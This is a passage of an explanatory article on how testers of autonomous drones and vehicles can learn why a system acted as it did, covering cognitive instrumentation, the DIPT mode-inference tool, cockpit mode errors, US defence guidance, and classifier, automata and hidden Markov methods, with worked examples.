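# Explaining an autonomous system's decisions to the people who test it

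## What do testers need explained?

Test and evaluation is the organised trial of a system, before and during its use, and the judgement people draw from it. When the system is autonomous, such as a drone that plans its own search or a car that drives itself, that judgement rests partly on explanations of why the system acted as it did, in terms that testers can check. Testers plan trials, run them or judge the results, and they are usually neither the developers who wrote the software nor the operators who will use it in the field. Their explanations can come from records the system makes of its own workings, or from someone who watches its behaviour from outside and infers the reason.

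Suppose several drones are searching an area for a marked target on the ground. One breaks off its search pattern and begins to circle. Nobody expected this, and nothing looks broken. The test team has to decide whether the drone is malfunctioning, responding correctly to something the team did not see, or doing something that looks sensible only by luck.

The search drones described in *A Software Tool for Evaluating Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (Homaifar, Karimoddini and colleagues, 2021) can present testers with this puzzle. The team of drones is called the Collaborative Unmanned Systems Technology Demonstrator (CUSTD). At any moment each drone is in one mode, meaning the behaviour it is carrying out: holding, flying a search pattern, surveying a possible target, or orbiting and observing. A trigger is the event or condition that makes it change modes. Four triggers can switch a drone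 from searching to orbiting: the search has run out of time, the search is complete, the battery is low, or the mission has been aborted. The drone flies the same circle in all four cases, so testers watching it can't tell which trigger caused the change. If the battery is low, the drone is behaving well and the testers only lacked a battery reading. If the search timed out with half the area unsearched, somebody probably set the time limit badly.

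The drone's target-detection status and the team's task assignment also matter to testers and are just as hard to see. Target-detection status is whether the drone's software has registered a target, and with what confidence. Task assignment is which vehicle in the team does which job. A CUSTD drone that finds a possible target stops searching to survey it only if it wins the auction that assigns the team's tasks. So a drone that flies straight past a target may have missed it, or may have found it and lost the auction. In a simulation, testers at least have truth data, the exact state of the test world, and can compare the target's actual position with the position the drone's software gives.

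Homaifar and colleagues frame the testers' questions as "Why did it do that?" and "What mode is it operating in now?" They built the Data-Driven Intelligent Prediction Tool (DIPT) to answer these questions by observing the system from outside. They offer no survey of testers to support this choice of questions, but it is reasonable because the action a tester sees does little to answer either one.

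### Why the action is not enough

An automated system follows instructions fixed in advance, so a tester can compare its actions with those instructions. For example, a tester can check whether an autopilot held the speed and altitude it was set to hold. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) defines an autonomous system as one that can devise a suitable course of action in circumstances nobody anticipated. Such a system receives a general mission and works out the rest, so its specification does not state the right action. An aircraft that meets an obstacle may pass it on the left or on the right, and both may be acceptable. The tester cannot judge the manoeuvre from the aircraft's track alone, because an aircraft that swerved to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there could leave the same track. The tester also has to ask whether the aircraft detected the obstacle, located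 it correctly and turned because of it.

*Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems*, a briefing by D'Amico and Young on their work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, traces the move from remotely operated to automated to autonomous systems. For autonomous systems, they require that the picture of the world the software builds from its sensors agree sufficiently with the operator's. Their list of needs for a test architecture explicitly includes what happened and why it happened.

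Testers don't need every decision explained. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020), a report for the US Department of Defense, sorts decisions into executive ones, which set goals; perceptual ones, which determine what the current situation is; and procedural ones, which pick the next step. The old measures mostly work for procedural decisions. For example, if a missile hits its target, the guidance was good. Perceptual decisions are harder to test. By the report's definition, even a landmine is autonomous, because it determines for itself whether a target is present. But testers don't need a landmine explained, because they understand how a pressure plate works and can infer that it won't distinguish a soldier from a farmer. A sentry robot that shoots at enemies who come too close does much the same job, but testers have to find out how it recognises an enemy and how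 it measures "too close".

Testing relies heavily on this kind of understanding because nobody can try everything. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, describe an explosion in the number of combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions. Testers sample a few of those combinations and generalise to the rest. They can do this safely with an aircraft's flight performance, since the same aerodynamics applies to every aircraft and lets them predict what happens between the points they measured. Decision-making has no shared physics of this kind, and Porter and colleagues point out that testers cannot even be sure that the factors they vary are the ones that drive the system's choices. A team might vary the size of the target marker from run to run and chart a clear improvement in detection, when the software was responding to the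 marker's contrast with the grass. The chart would accurately describe those runs but would be useless for predicting whether the system would detect a large green marker.

A successful run can also mislead testers. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ask how anyone knows that a vehicle passed its test for the right reason. In their example, a vehicle avoids a pedestrian. Its detection software may have worked, or a path planner with a random element may have happened to choose a route that missed the pedestrian. The vehicle may instead have responded to something else in the scene in a way that happened to be safe. The system may also have learned the test, much as a pupil memorises the answers.

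Repeating the test solves part of this problem. If a random planner missed the pedestrian by chance, enough repeat runs will expose it, and no one needs an explanation to see the collision. But a system that reliably responds to the wrong cue will pass every time until the cue is absent. The usual remedy is to vary the test, though Koopman and colleagues warn that varying the geometry of the traffic probably does not reveal a perception system that has overfitted to the objects in the test. Porter and colleagues would also keep the exact scoring criteria from developers, so that nobody can tune a system to them. These measures help, but a tester has to know which features to vary, and that already takes some idea of what the system is responding to. Koopman and colleagues leave open whether the problem can be solved without explainable AI, the research field that tries to make such systems'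 decisions intelligible. But they think a credible safety case will probably have to show, for each type of test, that the vehicle passed because it operated safely.

Failures need the same scrutiny, because a sound decision rule failing on a rare case can look the same in a single run as a bad rule that will fail predictably. Porter and colleagues observe that developers who cannot tell the difference may simply add more training data, with little assurance that it will fix the fault and some risk that it will disrupt behaviour that was previously fine.

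### The same questions in the cockpit

Airline pilots were asking these questions decades before DIPT. In the 1980s, airliners such as the Boeing 757 entered service with flight management systems, computers that can fly a programmed route and give the crew many modes for doing so. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, studied 757 crews at two US airlines over three years. The pilots liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload and errors. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, note that about 55 per cent of the pilots in Wiener's survey with more than a year on the 757 agreed that the automation still surprised them. They also repeat his summary of the questions crews ask most often: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They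 add a fourth: how in the world did we get into that mode?

The fourth question relates to the hazard of mode errors, which occur when a person acts in a way that suits one mode while the machine is in another. On a word processor, a mode error wastes a few keystrokes, and the machine does nothing more until the next command. A flight management system can change mode by itself, when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, for instance, or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration. The crew then needs to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do, an ability Sarter and Woods call mode awareness.

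Researchers collected incident reports from 135 pilots of the Boeing 737-300. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. In another incident, air traffic control had levelled an aircraft off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not changed the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it stayed level. Its speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190 by the time the pilots worked out why. They needed to know that the computer still held the old cruise altitude, which they could not have learned by watching the aircraft.

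The 1990 crash at Bangalore is a severe example of the same gap. According to Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. This put the aircraft into a mode in which the engines idle, the aircraft descends to hold its speed, and the automation ignores the altitude limits that the crew has programmed. The same selection would not have had this effect farther from the previous target. The crew discovered that the aircraft was in this mode ten seconds before impact.

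In a simulator study, twenty airline pilots had to abort a take-off. Thirteen did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them explained afterwards that he had been following standard procedure and had not understood what the automation was doing. An observer who scored only actions would have credited him with knowledge he did not have, so people, too, can pass a test without the understanding it was meant to measure.

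Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, later found that crews generally notice such a misunderstanding from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour, and seldom from the displays meant to show what the automation is doing. They conclude that the danger of surprise is greatest when the automation acts without an immediate instruction and gives weak feedback, and the user's understanding of it has gaps. A tester facing a new drone has all three problems. The drone is designed to act without instruction, its only feedback may be a track on a map, and the trial is supposed to build the understanding that the tester lacks.

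### Which question, and when

The cockpit research applies only partly to testers, because pilots and testers want answers for different purposes. A pilot has to recover the flight and can usually switch the automation off. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that knowing when to do so was the most important thing to learn. A drone's future operator is in a similar position and mainly needs to know where the system works well and where it does not. Developers want to find the flaw and repair it, and they can read their own code. Testers also need to locate the fault, at least well enough to say whether the system misperceived the scene, chose badly or failed to carry out a good choice. But they also have to vouch for the system's behaviour in scenarios nobody has run, decide what to try next, and keep people and property on the test range safe.

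| What the tester has to do | What the tester asks | When the question is most pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the range safe | What is it doing, and what will it do next? | Live control |
| Choose the next test | What does it believe, and why did it do this and not that? | Between runs |
| Locate a fault | What did it believe, and why did it do this and not that? | Later analysis |
| Predict behaviour in untried scenarios | What will it do there? | Planning |

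Here, what the software "believes" means the state of the world it has stored, such as a target's position or a cruise altitude. The question "why this and not that" covers choices between actions (why did the drone orbit instead of continuing to search?) and between vehicles (why did this drone get the survey job instead of the one nearer the target?).

Some of the safety work needs no explanation. Lutz and colleagues describe a test system with an onboard processor, the Watchdog, which compares the aircraft's telemetry with limits the test director set beforehand. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the Watchdog takes control away from the autonomy software and commands the autopilot directly. To enforce a boundary, it needs only the boundary and the aircraft's position. Immediately afterwards, the director needs to know why the aircraft crossed it, to decide whether to resume, repeat the run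 under slightly different conditions or go on to another test. If the aircraft crossed the boundary because its position estimate was wrong, a repeat would be reckless. If it was correctly following a simulated target that the testers had placed too near the edge, they can move the target and fly again.

Testers controlling a live run need an explanation within seconds, and it can be rough, because a tester who halts the run over a wrongly suspected fault loses an afternoon. After the run, there is time to replay the logs and compare them with the truth data. Explanations must then be more accurate because other people will act on them. A wrong one leads developers to repair the wrong component, and it leads the team to make wrong assumptions in the next test plan about which scenarios it can safely leave out.

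## Can the reasons be recorded inside the system?

The most direct way to learn why a drone began to circle is to have its software record what it detected, what it stored and which options it compared. The sensors and logging built into autonomy software to do this are called cognitive instrumentation. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) defines cognitive instrumentation as any measurement of the internal states of the modules that make a system autonomous, and compares it with measuring temperature or voltage in hardware. The instrumentation can be used only during testing, or it can stay in the system to warn of problems in the field.

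### What the software has to log

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes an autonomous system's decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting covers both recognising objects and working out what they mean for the mission, so it helps to split it into perception and reasoning. A useful log then covers five stages: observation, perception, reasoning, decision and action.

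| Stage | What the log holds | What testers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera frames or radar returns, with times and sensor settings | What a working sensor should pick up from that position |
| Perception | Objects detected, with their type, position and confidence | Truth data |
| Reasoning | The world model (the software's stored picture of its surroundings and itself) and every change to it | Truth data, and what the mission requires |
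| Planning | The options considered, their scores and the one chosen | Mission priorities, given the world model at that moment |
| Action | Commands sent and the movement that followed | The chosen plan |

Testers should judge each stage on the input it received. Sparrow and colleagues count a choice as bad only if the world model is complete and correct and the choice still conflicts with the mission's goals. A planner is not at fault if it ignores a target missing from its world model. Timing also matters, because a correct detection that reaches the planner two seconds late can do as much harm as a false one.

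Comparing the world model with truth data is harder than it appears in the table. A machine's world model may look nothing like a person's, and Sparrow and colleagues expect that translating it into terms a tester can check will itself be difficult. Correctness also depends on the mission. For example, a model that stores the ground as flat is adequate for a drone that only searches, but not for one that has to land.

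### A missed target, traced back

Suppose a search drone flies directly over a green marker and carries on with its search pattern. The testers know where the marker was, and they have the drone's log. They start with the camera frames, which are sharp and show the marker, so the camera worked. The detection software drew a box around the marker in every frame, but its confidence never rose above 0.35, and the drone registers a target only at 0.6, so the world model contains no target. The planner compared continuing the search with returning home and chose to continue, which was right given that world model. The autopilot then flew the planned path, so the testers can place the fault in perception.

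Different entries would have pointed the testers to a different cause. Black frames would have meant a sensor fault. If the detector had scored the marker at 0.9 but the world model had placed it 200 metres away, they would first have suspected a coding error in the conversion from image to map coordinates. If the world model had held the marker in the right place and the drone had still flown on, they would have looked at the planner, or at the team's auction for the survey job, which this drone might have lost.

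A score of 0.35 can have several causes, and the team cannot tell them apart from the log alone. They can run the saved frames through a reference copy of the trained detector on a desktop computer. If the copy scores the marker at 0.9, the detector is sound and the drone's code is mishandling the images, perhaps by swapping two colour channels. If the copy also gives 0.35, the detector has learned to score this marker low, and the team can check its training pictures next. Perhaps nearly all of them show markers on pale, dry grass, while this one lay on dark, wet grass. The developers can add pictures of wet grass, retrain the detector and test it on frames it has never processed. A much better score would suggest that the original training data had too few such pictures. If the score stays low however many pictures they add, the problem may be the algorithm, or the camera may not capture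 enough detail to tell the marker from the grass.

Sparrow and colleagues warn that this last comparison is weakest for rare targets. Developers with few examples tend to reuse them, so the training pictures look like the ones used for checking, and a detector that has only learned the quirks of those pictures will score well on both sets.

Some faults also have no complete fix. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a radar that finds objects by their motion. Fast vehicles stand out from the background, so a radar that misses them was built wrongly and can be fixed. Slow vehicles are easily confused with objects moving in the wind, and any threshold that reduces false alarms also misses real targets. A parked vehicle may be indistinguishable from its surroundings. The drone's threshold involves the same kind of trade-off. At 0.3 the drone would have registered the marker, but it might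 also have stopped to survey every bush.

A world model that is accurate but incomplete is the hardest case to spot in a log. Sparrow and colleagues describe a vehicle that uses the grip of its wheels to decide how to brake. If it stores nothing about temperature or recent weather, it may brake badly on ice even though every entry in its log agrees with the truth data. Testers will find this fault only if they ask what information the decision needed. They should ask early, because the remedy may be to add another sensor.

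### From a proposal to official guidance

The case for this kind of record came largely from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government. In June 2018 Sparrow and colleagues argued that mission scores and outside testing could not establish that a system's decisions are dependable, because there are too many situations to try. Three months later, Haugh and colleagues listed four uses for explanations: diagnosing faults, predicting behaviour, finding the limits within which a system is dependable, and helping people who work with it trust it appropriately. They expected each use to need its own kind of explanation, since one detailed enough for a developer to repair a fault could be far too unwieldy for a commander.

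In *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, Tate (2019) ties the method to the assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is dependable enough to use in stated conditions. He wants evidence of "the right behavior for the right reasons" because reasons carry over to situations that nobody will test. One of his examples is PilotNet, an Nvidia neural network that steers a car directly from camera images. An analysis of which pixels influenced the steering showed that the road surface had almost no effect and that the network relied on features marking the road's edges. Knowing this helps a test team choose what to try next, such as a road with snow-covered edges rather than more kinds of asphalt, from which it would probably learn little.

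By September 2019, an online course for the Pentagon's acquisition staff included the institute's list of challenges and methods, among them cognitive instrumentation. The 2025 guidebook recommends cognitive instrumentation to government test teams. It advises them to have tools embedded in the system that capture data live, both during tests and in operation. It also advises them to log sensor readings, the software's internal picture of its surroundings and the paths its decisions took. Its other recommendations are displays that highlight where the software was uncertain and trials in which testers deliberately change the environment and watch how the internal record changes.

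The guidebook describes several drawbacks of instrumentation, which makes testing more complex and requires specialist tools and staff. Building the framework into the software can be expensive, and the volume of data may overwhelm the people who analyse it. For components that use AI, the records may not be enough to make the system understandable, so testers may also need explainable-AI tools.

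The guidebook says cognitive instrumentation can help with ten separate challenges, from security to ethics. Yet seven years after the institute's papers, it still calls the method "emerging" and says that resources for it are lacking. The only reference it gives is a general survey of explainable AI from 2019. Its chapter on the method cites no trial in which testers with such records found faults faster or more accurately than testers without them. The reasoning behind the method is strong, since a fault inside the software must leave some trace there, but the guidebook does little to help a test team estimate how much the method will save.

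Testers also need the records in a form they can use. The Department of Defense observes that designers sometimes overlook test staff when considering who will interact with an autonomous system, and its guidebook recommends an interface made for them. The interface should show the system's status and responses in real time, store the cognitive data with the rest of the test data, and include an emergency stop. It should also let testers create scenarios, alter sensor readings, inject software faults and override the control algorithms.

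The ability to intervene helps with explanation as well as safety. In the example of the missed marker, a tester could insert the marker into the world model and fly the pass again. If the drone then turned to survey it, that would be better evidence that the planner was not at fault than a plausible reading of the log. The guidebook cautions that injected events may not be as complex as real conditions. For further help, it refers readers to general material on usability, so a team designing such an interface will have to work out for itself how to display the contents of the world model.

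### What US policy requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, requires designers to choose technology and data that are open to inspection and audit, and "explainable by relevant personnel". The degree required depends on the potential consequences of an unintended attack or of interference by outsiders. The system must also give operators transparent feedback on its status. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the clause on explanation was new in 2023. He links it to the rise of deep learning, whose networks are often hard to explain, and to the department's ethical principles for AI.

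Under the clause, people should be able to explain the technology. A weapon that generates no explanations of its own could comply if its staff had adequate records and understood them. The clause does not require a log of decisions, though it is hard to see how anyone could audit a learned system's choices without one.

The directive also requires testers to identify any new operating states, or modes, when a weapon's software changes after its first operational tests. Each new or revised state needs its own tests. A change to the state transition matrix, the table of which modes can lead to which, may mean testing the whole system again.

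The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, such as a search drone that carries only a camera. The guidebook still advises test teams to apply the directive's principles to every autonomous system. For unarmed systems this is only good practice, and a supplier can decline to follow it unless the contract requires it.

### Why a log does not answer "why"

Haugh and colleagues argue that measurements "are not the explanation". A complete record of a system's internal state is too complex for anyone to follow, and a small sample usually leaves out what matters. Someone has to find the smallest set of measurements that can support an explanation, then build a model that produces the explanation from them.

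Researchers at the University of Southern California had met a version of this problem years earlier, while building systems that let trainees question simulated soldiers after a military exercise. Their work includes *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* by Core, Lane and colleagues (2006). The systems could use a log to answer questions about who, what, where and when. To answer why, the systems also needed the behaviour model, meaning the goals and rules that the simulated soldiers' software used to choose their actions.

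The circling drone's log might record that it began to orbit at 14:02, with 19 per cent of its battery left and 30 minutes into its search. From the log alone, the tester can't tell whether the battery level or the search time triggered the orbit. If the tester also knows that the drone orbits when its battery falls below 20 per cent or its search passes 45 minutes, they can tell that it was the battery.

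A learned component has no such rules to consult. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training, and Haugh and colleagues stress that many steps separate a list of those weights from a statement such as "it recognises cats by their ears". Some researchers instead design systems to report their own reasons, but Haugh and colleagues point out that a tester can verify these reports only by measuring what happened inside the system.

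Leilani Gilpin's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), proposes building explanation into the system's architecture. Monitors check whether each subsystem's output is reasonable and give the reasons in a common symbolic language. A component called the synthesizer then reconciles the subsystems' accounts. Suppose a car's camera software labels a shape ahead as a shadow, but its laser scanner reports a solid object two metres tall. A shadow would not reflect the laser beam, so the synthesizer can reject the camera's label. It produces an argument tree, which a tester can use to trace the conclusion back to its evidence or to query what would have happened if the evidence had been different.

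This design suits testers because disagreement between subsystems is often the first sign of a fault. But a monitor checks whether an output makes sense, which does not show how the output was computed. The tester learns that the camera software was wrong about the shadow and still has to find out why. If both subsystems make the same mistake, there may be no disagreement to reveal it.

Michael Winikoff, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, argues for explaining several components together. This matters when a decision's cause runs through more than one of them. For example, a drone might abandon its search because its planner predicts that the battery won't last. The planner predicts this because the navigation software reported a strong headwind, and the software reported the headwind because ice had blocked the airspeed sensor. An explanation of the planner alone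 would be true, but it would lead the developers to inspect the battery instead of the sensor. The guidebook warns of the same danger, that integrated systems can fail even though every component appears to work.

### When testers can't get inside

Testers often can't read the records that all of this depends on. The guidebook tells government evaluators to expect that some suppliers will call key data proprietary and refuse to share it. Suppliers may also use their own labels and formats because no contract required otherwise. Programmes buy commercial software to save time and money, sometimes with little evidence of how it behaves. Other systems were designed without logging, and a small drone may have no room for it. Sparrow and colleagues expect limits on size, weight and power to restrict instrumentation in military systems.

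The main argument for demanding access by contract is that a buyer can specify what the software must record before the design is fixed, whereas afterwards the supplier may have to rebuild it. The guidebook recommends open architectures, in which the government owns the interfaces between modules and the design includes hooks for cognitive instrumentation. Test teams could then reuse their tools from one programme to the next and compare competing products directly. US law already requires a modular open approach. The guidebook says the drawbacks of this approach include the cost of maintaining the standards, less freedom for designers, and the risk that an adversary learns how the system is built.

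Inference from outside works on a finished product without the supplier's consent. It also doesn't interfere with the software, whereas monitoring a running program usually takes some computing time and could alter the behaviour under test. Testers can also use it to check the supplier's records, which can be incomplete or wrong. But the guidebook overstates what continuous testing can do when it presents it as a way to ensure that a component stays predictable and safe even when its internal mechanisms are unknown. Repeated tests can't guarantee how a component will respond to a situation that nobody has tried.

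A buyer who cannot get everything should at least insist on the messages that pass between modules. For the missed marker, these would include the camera frames and the score of 0.35, which would be enough to place the fault in perception without the supplier revealing how its detector works. The tester would still need the training pictures or the supplier's help to tell whether the cause was inadequate training data or a poor algorithm. Without such an agreement, a tester who receives a sealed commercial drone can observe only its behaviour and must infer the rest, as DIPT does.

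## How can a tester tell which mode the system is in by watching it?

DIPT uses telemetry, which is a stream of measurements of the drone's flight, and scenario data, which describe the mission the testers set. A test team can often get both without opening the drone's software. One inference engine uses these data to work out the drone's mode, and a second, based on fuzzy logic, estimates whether the drone has detected a target. DIPT's display shows the tester both results, a reason for the drone's behaviour and an explanation of why this drone got its task.

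CUSTD began as real hardware. In October 2010, Georgia Tech's *Two Robotic Aircraft & Ground Vehicle Collaborate at Rodeo* described a team of two aircraft with nine-foot wingspans and a driverless Porsche Cayenne. A person guided the aircraft through take-off, and then they navigated and searched for targets on their own. When an aircraft found a target, it radioed the coordinates to the car and could request a closer look from the second aircraft. The developers had made more than 50 test flights over the previous year. Homaifar and colleagues tried DIPT on a simulated version of the drones.

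DIPT's trained model covers CUSTD's four modes (hold, fly search pattern, survey target, and fly orbit and observe). In an invented example flight, the drone starts in hold and changes to its search pattern when it receives an area to search. Twelve minutes later, its software registers a possible target. The drone wins the team's auction for the survey job, so it leaves the pattern and surveys the target. It then resumes searching until minute 30, when its battery runs low and it begins to orbit.

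The flight path alone may not identify even these four modes. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so if it has to hold after take-off it flies in circles, much as it does when it orbits and observes. Scenario data can help a tester tell the two modes apart, because a drone that is circling before it has received a search area is probably holding.

### How the learning classifier system works

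The engine that infers the mode is a learning classifier system, a program that learns if-then rules from examples. One rule might be that if the battery is between 0 and 25 per cent, the mode is orbit. *Evolving Multi-label Classification Rules by Exploiting High-order Label Correlation* (Nazmi, Yan and colleagues, 2020), which Homaifar co-wrote, represents such a range as a centre and a spread, here 12.5 plus or minus 12.5. A rule can have a range for each measurement, and it matches a moment of flight only if every measurement falls inside its range.

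*Learning from Data using XCS* (Ayele, Homaifar and colleagues, 2008) sets out one widely used version of the algorithm and applies it to route planning for ground vehicles. Each rule has a prediction of the reward it will earn, an estimate of its typical prediction error, and a fitness score that depends on its accuracy relative to competing rules. The example below uses this version's formulas with invented numbers.

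| Rule | If | Then the mode is | Forecast reward | Usual error | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Battery 0–25% | Orbit | 900 | 100 | 0.6 |
| B | Battery 0–50% and search time 0–45 min | Orbit | 600 | 400 | 0.4 |
| C | Search time 20–60 min | Search | 500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| D | Battery 60–100% | Search | 800 | 200 | 0.7 |

In the next training example, the battery is at 18 per cent, the drone has been searching for 30 minutes, and the correct mode is orbit. Rules A, B and C match, and D does not. The system scores each mode by averaging the forecasts of the rules that propose it, weighted by fitness. Rules A and B propose orbit, which scores 0.6 × 900 + 0.4 × 600, divided by their total fitness of 1.0, or 780. Only rule C proposes search, which scores 500. The system therefore predicts orbit, which is correct and earns the full reward of 1,000.

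The forecasts of rules A and B now move a fifth of the way towards the reward they received. A's forecast rises from 900 to 920 and B's from 600 to 680. A was off by 100 and B by 400, the same as their usual errors, so their error figures don't change. If accuracy falls in proportion to error, A is four times as accurate as B, and their shares of the total accuracy are 0.8 and 0.2. Each rule's fitness also moves a fifth of the way towards its share, so A's rises from 0.6 to 0.64 and B's falls from 0.4 to 0.36. Both rules gave the right answer, but B loses influence because its forecasts are less accurate.

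Rule C was wrong but received no penalty, because this version updates only the rules behind the chosen answer. In training, it therefore sometimes chooses an answer at random to find out which rules fail. A more direct method is possible when the correct mode is known for every example. *Fuzzy-UCS Revisited* (Shiraishi, Hayamizu and Hashiyama, 2023) describes a supervised version that updates every matching rule each time. Nazmi and colleagues also use a supervised version, in which a rule's fitness can be the fraction of its matches that it got exactly right, raised to a power chosen by the user. With a power of 10, a rule that is right 90 per cent of the time has a fitness of about 0.35, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time has about 0.006, so mediocre rules soon have almost no influence.

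If no suitable rule matches an example, the system creates one with ranges around that example. It also creates rules with a genetic algorithm, which picks two fit rules, copies them, swaps parts of their conditions and makes small random changes. For example, A and B could produce a rule with A's battery range and B's limit on search time. If A were already accurate, the new rule would add nothing, since A covers all the same cases. The system can then absorb the new rule into A and count it as another copy of A.

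DIPT's rules also include defaults with exceptions. For example, a default might be that a drone that has started its search is still searching, with the exception that it is orbiting if its battery is low. One broad default can replace hundreds of narrow rules, but it can mislead a tester because it holds only when no exception applies. After training, a compaction step removes unnecessary rules.

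This approach appeals to testers because they can read the result. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) calls learning classifier systems highly interpretable because people can trace each prediction to particular rules. This is true of any single rule but less helpful if 40 overlapping rules have voted on the answer, so interpretability depends heavily on how far compaction shrinks the rule set.

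### How well did DIPT learn the modes?

Homaifar and colleagues report two sets of training figures without reconciling them. One set is 5,000 training instances and 120,000 iterations, and the other is 9,000 instances, 16,000 rules and 15,000 iterations. The researchers do not give an accuracy percentage for the inferred modes.

If each iteration processes one example, as in the standard algorithm, the first run went through every example 24 times on average and the second fewer than twice. The second also has more rules than examples, so it may have come close to memorising its training flights rather than learning general rules about the drones. Only a test on flights it had never processed could show which.

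Even an accuracy percentage could mislead. If a drone spends 54 minutes of an hour's flight searching, a program that always answers "search" is right 90 per cent of the time but useless to a tester. A useful report would give the accuracy for each mode and how long the tool takes to detect a change of mode. The follow-up study on CUSTD, *Automatic Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems* (2022), tests the drones' perception, so it does not provide these figures.

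Homaifar and colleagues sensibly chose a system whose code they could access, so that they could check the inferred modes against the real ones. The Georgia Tech Research Institute had built the system, CUSTD, and was also a partner in DIPT. Without such access, nobody can say whether a tool of this kind is right. However, they don't report how well the inferred modes matched the real ones.

### Does DIPT use only external observation?

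Homaifar and colleagues say their method uses only external observations and does not require "complete knowledge" of the system's internal processing. This is a fair description of DIPT in use, because the tool does not change the drone's software or read its mode from memory.

Building DIPT took much more. Someone had to decide that the drones have these four modes, and the researchers pieced together the state machine (the map of modes and the changes between them) from experts and published papers. CUSTD's developers had also published the rules for changing modes, which the researchers used in training. A tester with a sealed commercial drone may have neither a state machine nor these rules.

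To the extent that the published rules supplied the right answers for training, a good result would show that the learning classifier system had rediscovered rules its authors already had. The tool could still be useful, because a tester watching a screen can't apply a dozen transition rules to live telemetry by hand. But testers most need it when a drone breaks its own rules. If a software fault keeps a drone in search mode with 15 per cent of its battery left, a tool that has learned to associate a low battery with orbiting may report orbiting, the mode the drone should be in. Researchers could test for this by planting such faults in the simulated drones and counting how often DIPT reports the real mode.

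### Learning the state machine from recorded runs

Automata learning aims to infer the state machine from the system's behaviour, so that the tester doesn't have to guess it. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) divides the field into active and passive methods. An active learner chooses input sequences, runs them on the system and records the responses. Once it has a candidate state machine, it looks for a sequence to which the candidate and the system respond differently, and corrects the candidate. This can take thousands of runs, which the paper considers impractical for software agents working on live systems. That many runs would be no easier on real drones, but a simulator makes them much more practical. The learner can also work directly on the program, as Selvaraj, Farooqui and colleagues did for cars in *Automatically Learning Formal Models from Autonomous Driving Software*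 (2022), but that again requires access to the program.

A passive learner works only from recorded runs. Suppose one drone goes from hold to search to orbit, and another goes from hold to search, survey, search and orbit. The learner first draws each run as a separate branch, then merges points that seem to lead to the same later behavior. The second drone's two periods of searching look alike, so the learner merges them into one mode. This creates a loop in which the drone can alternate between search and survey any number of times, although no drone in the data surveyed two targets. The recorded runs can't show whether the loop is correct or the real drone is limited to one survey per flight.

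*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* presents a more limited method, which uses two to ten recorded runs to find the states that every successful run must pass through and separate them from optional ones. For the search drones, it might show that every successful mission includes the search. A tester could then flag any run that skips the search, without having the full state machine.

A hybrid automaton is a state machine in which each mode also has its own equations of motion, so it suits aircraft well. But all of these methods need somebody to divide the flight into events first. The sample aircraft traces in *Conservative Hybrid Automata from Development Artifacts* (2021) list positions together with named steps such as a left turn, a right turn or a descent. A tester who has only a track on a map must decide where a turn begins and what counts as a descent. If two modes produce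 the same events, the learner will probably merge them.

A learned model can still reveal something missing from a team's specification. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that state machines learned from an autopilot revealed the conditions under which the aircraft can be expected to reach its set altitude. The original requirements did not explicitly cover these conditions.

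### Hidden Markov models

A tester who cannot see the mode directly can estimate it with a hidden Markov model. The model specifies how likely the system is to change from one mode to another at each step, and how likely each observation is in each mode. The tester can use these to update the probability of every mode as new data arrive.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone is either searching or orbiting, and an observer is 90 per cent sure it is searching. At each step, a searching drone has a 5 per cent chance of starting to orbit, and an orbiting drone continues to orbit. Before the next observation, the probability of searching is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, and the probability of orbiting is 0.145. The drone then makes a tight turn. Searching drones turn tightly in 10 per cent of steps, at the ends of their search lines, and orbiting drones in 90 per cent. Multiplying each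 mode's probability by its rate of tight turns gives 0.0855 for searching and 0.1305 for orbiting, so the probability of orbiting is now about 60 per cent. After a second tight turn it is about 94 per cent.

This suits a tester because the answer includes a measure of its uncertainty. A single turn at the end of a search line doesn't set off a false alarm, and continued circling soon removes the doubt. The model assumes that successive observations are independent once the mode is known, so one long turn sampled every second would count as many separate pieces of evidence and make the estimate far too certain. The model also assumes a fixed chance of leaving a mode at each step, which is a poor fit for a search that ends at a set time limit.

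If the team has flights labelled with the correct modes, it can estimate the model's probabilities by counting. If not, standard algorithms can estimate them from unlabelled flights, provided the team chooses how many modes to look for. Modes found this way have no names. The model may separate "mode 1" from "mode 2" very well, but the tester still has to work out that mode 2 is orbiting.

### Plan recognition

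In plan recognition, the observer works out how the drone would fly towards each possible goal, then checks which of these flights matches the real one.

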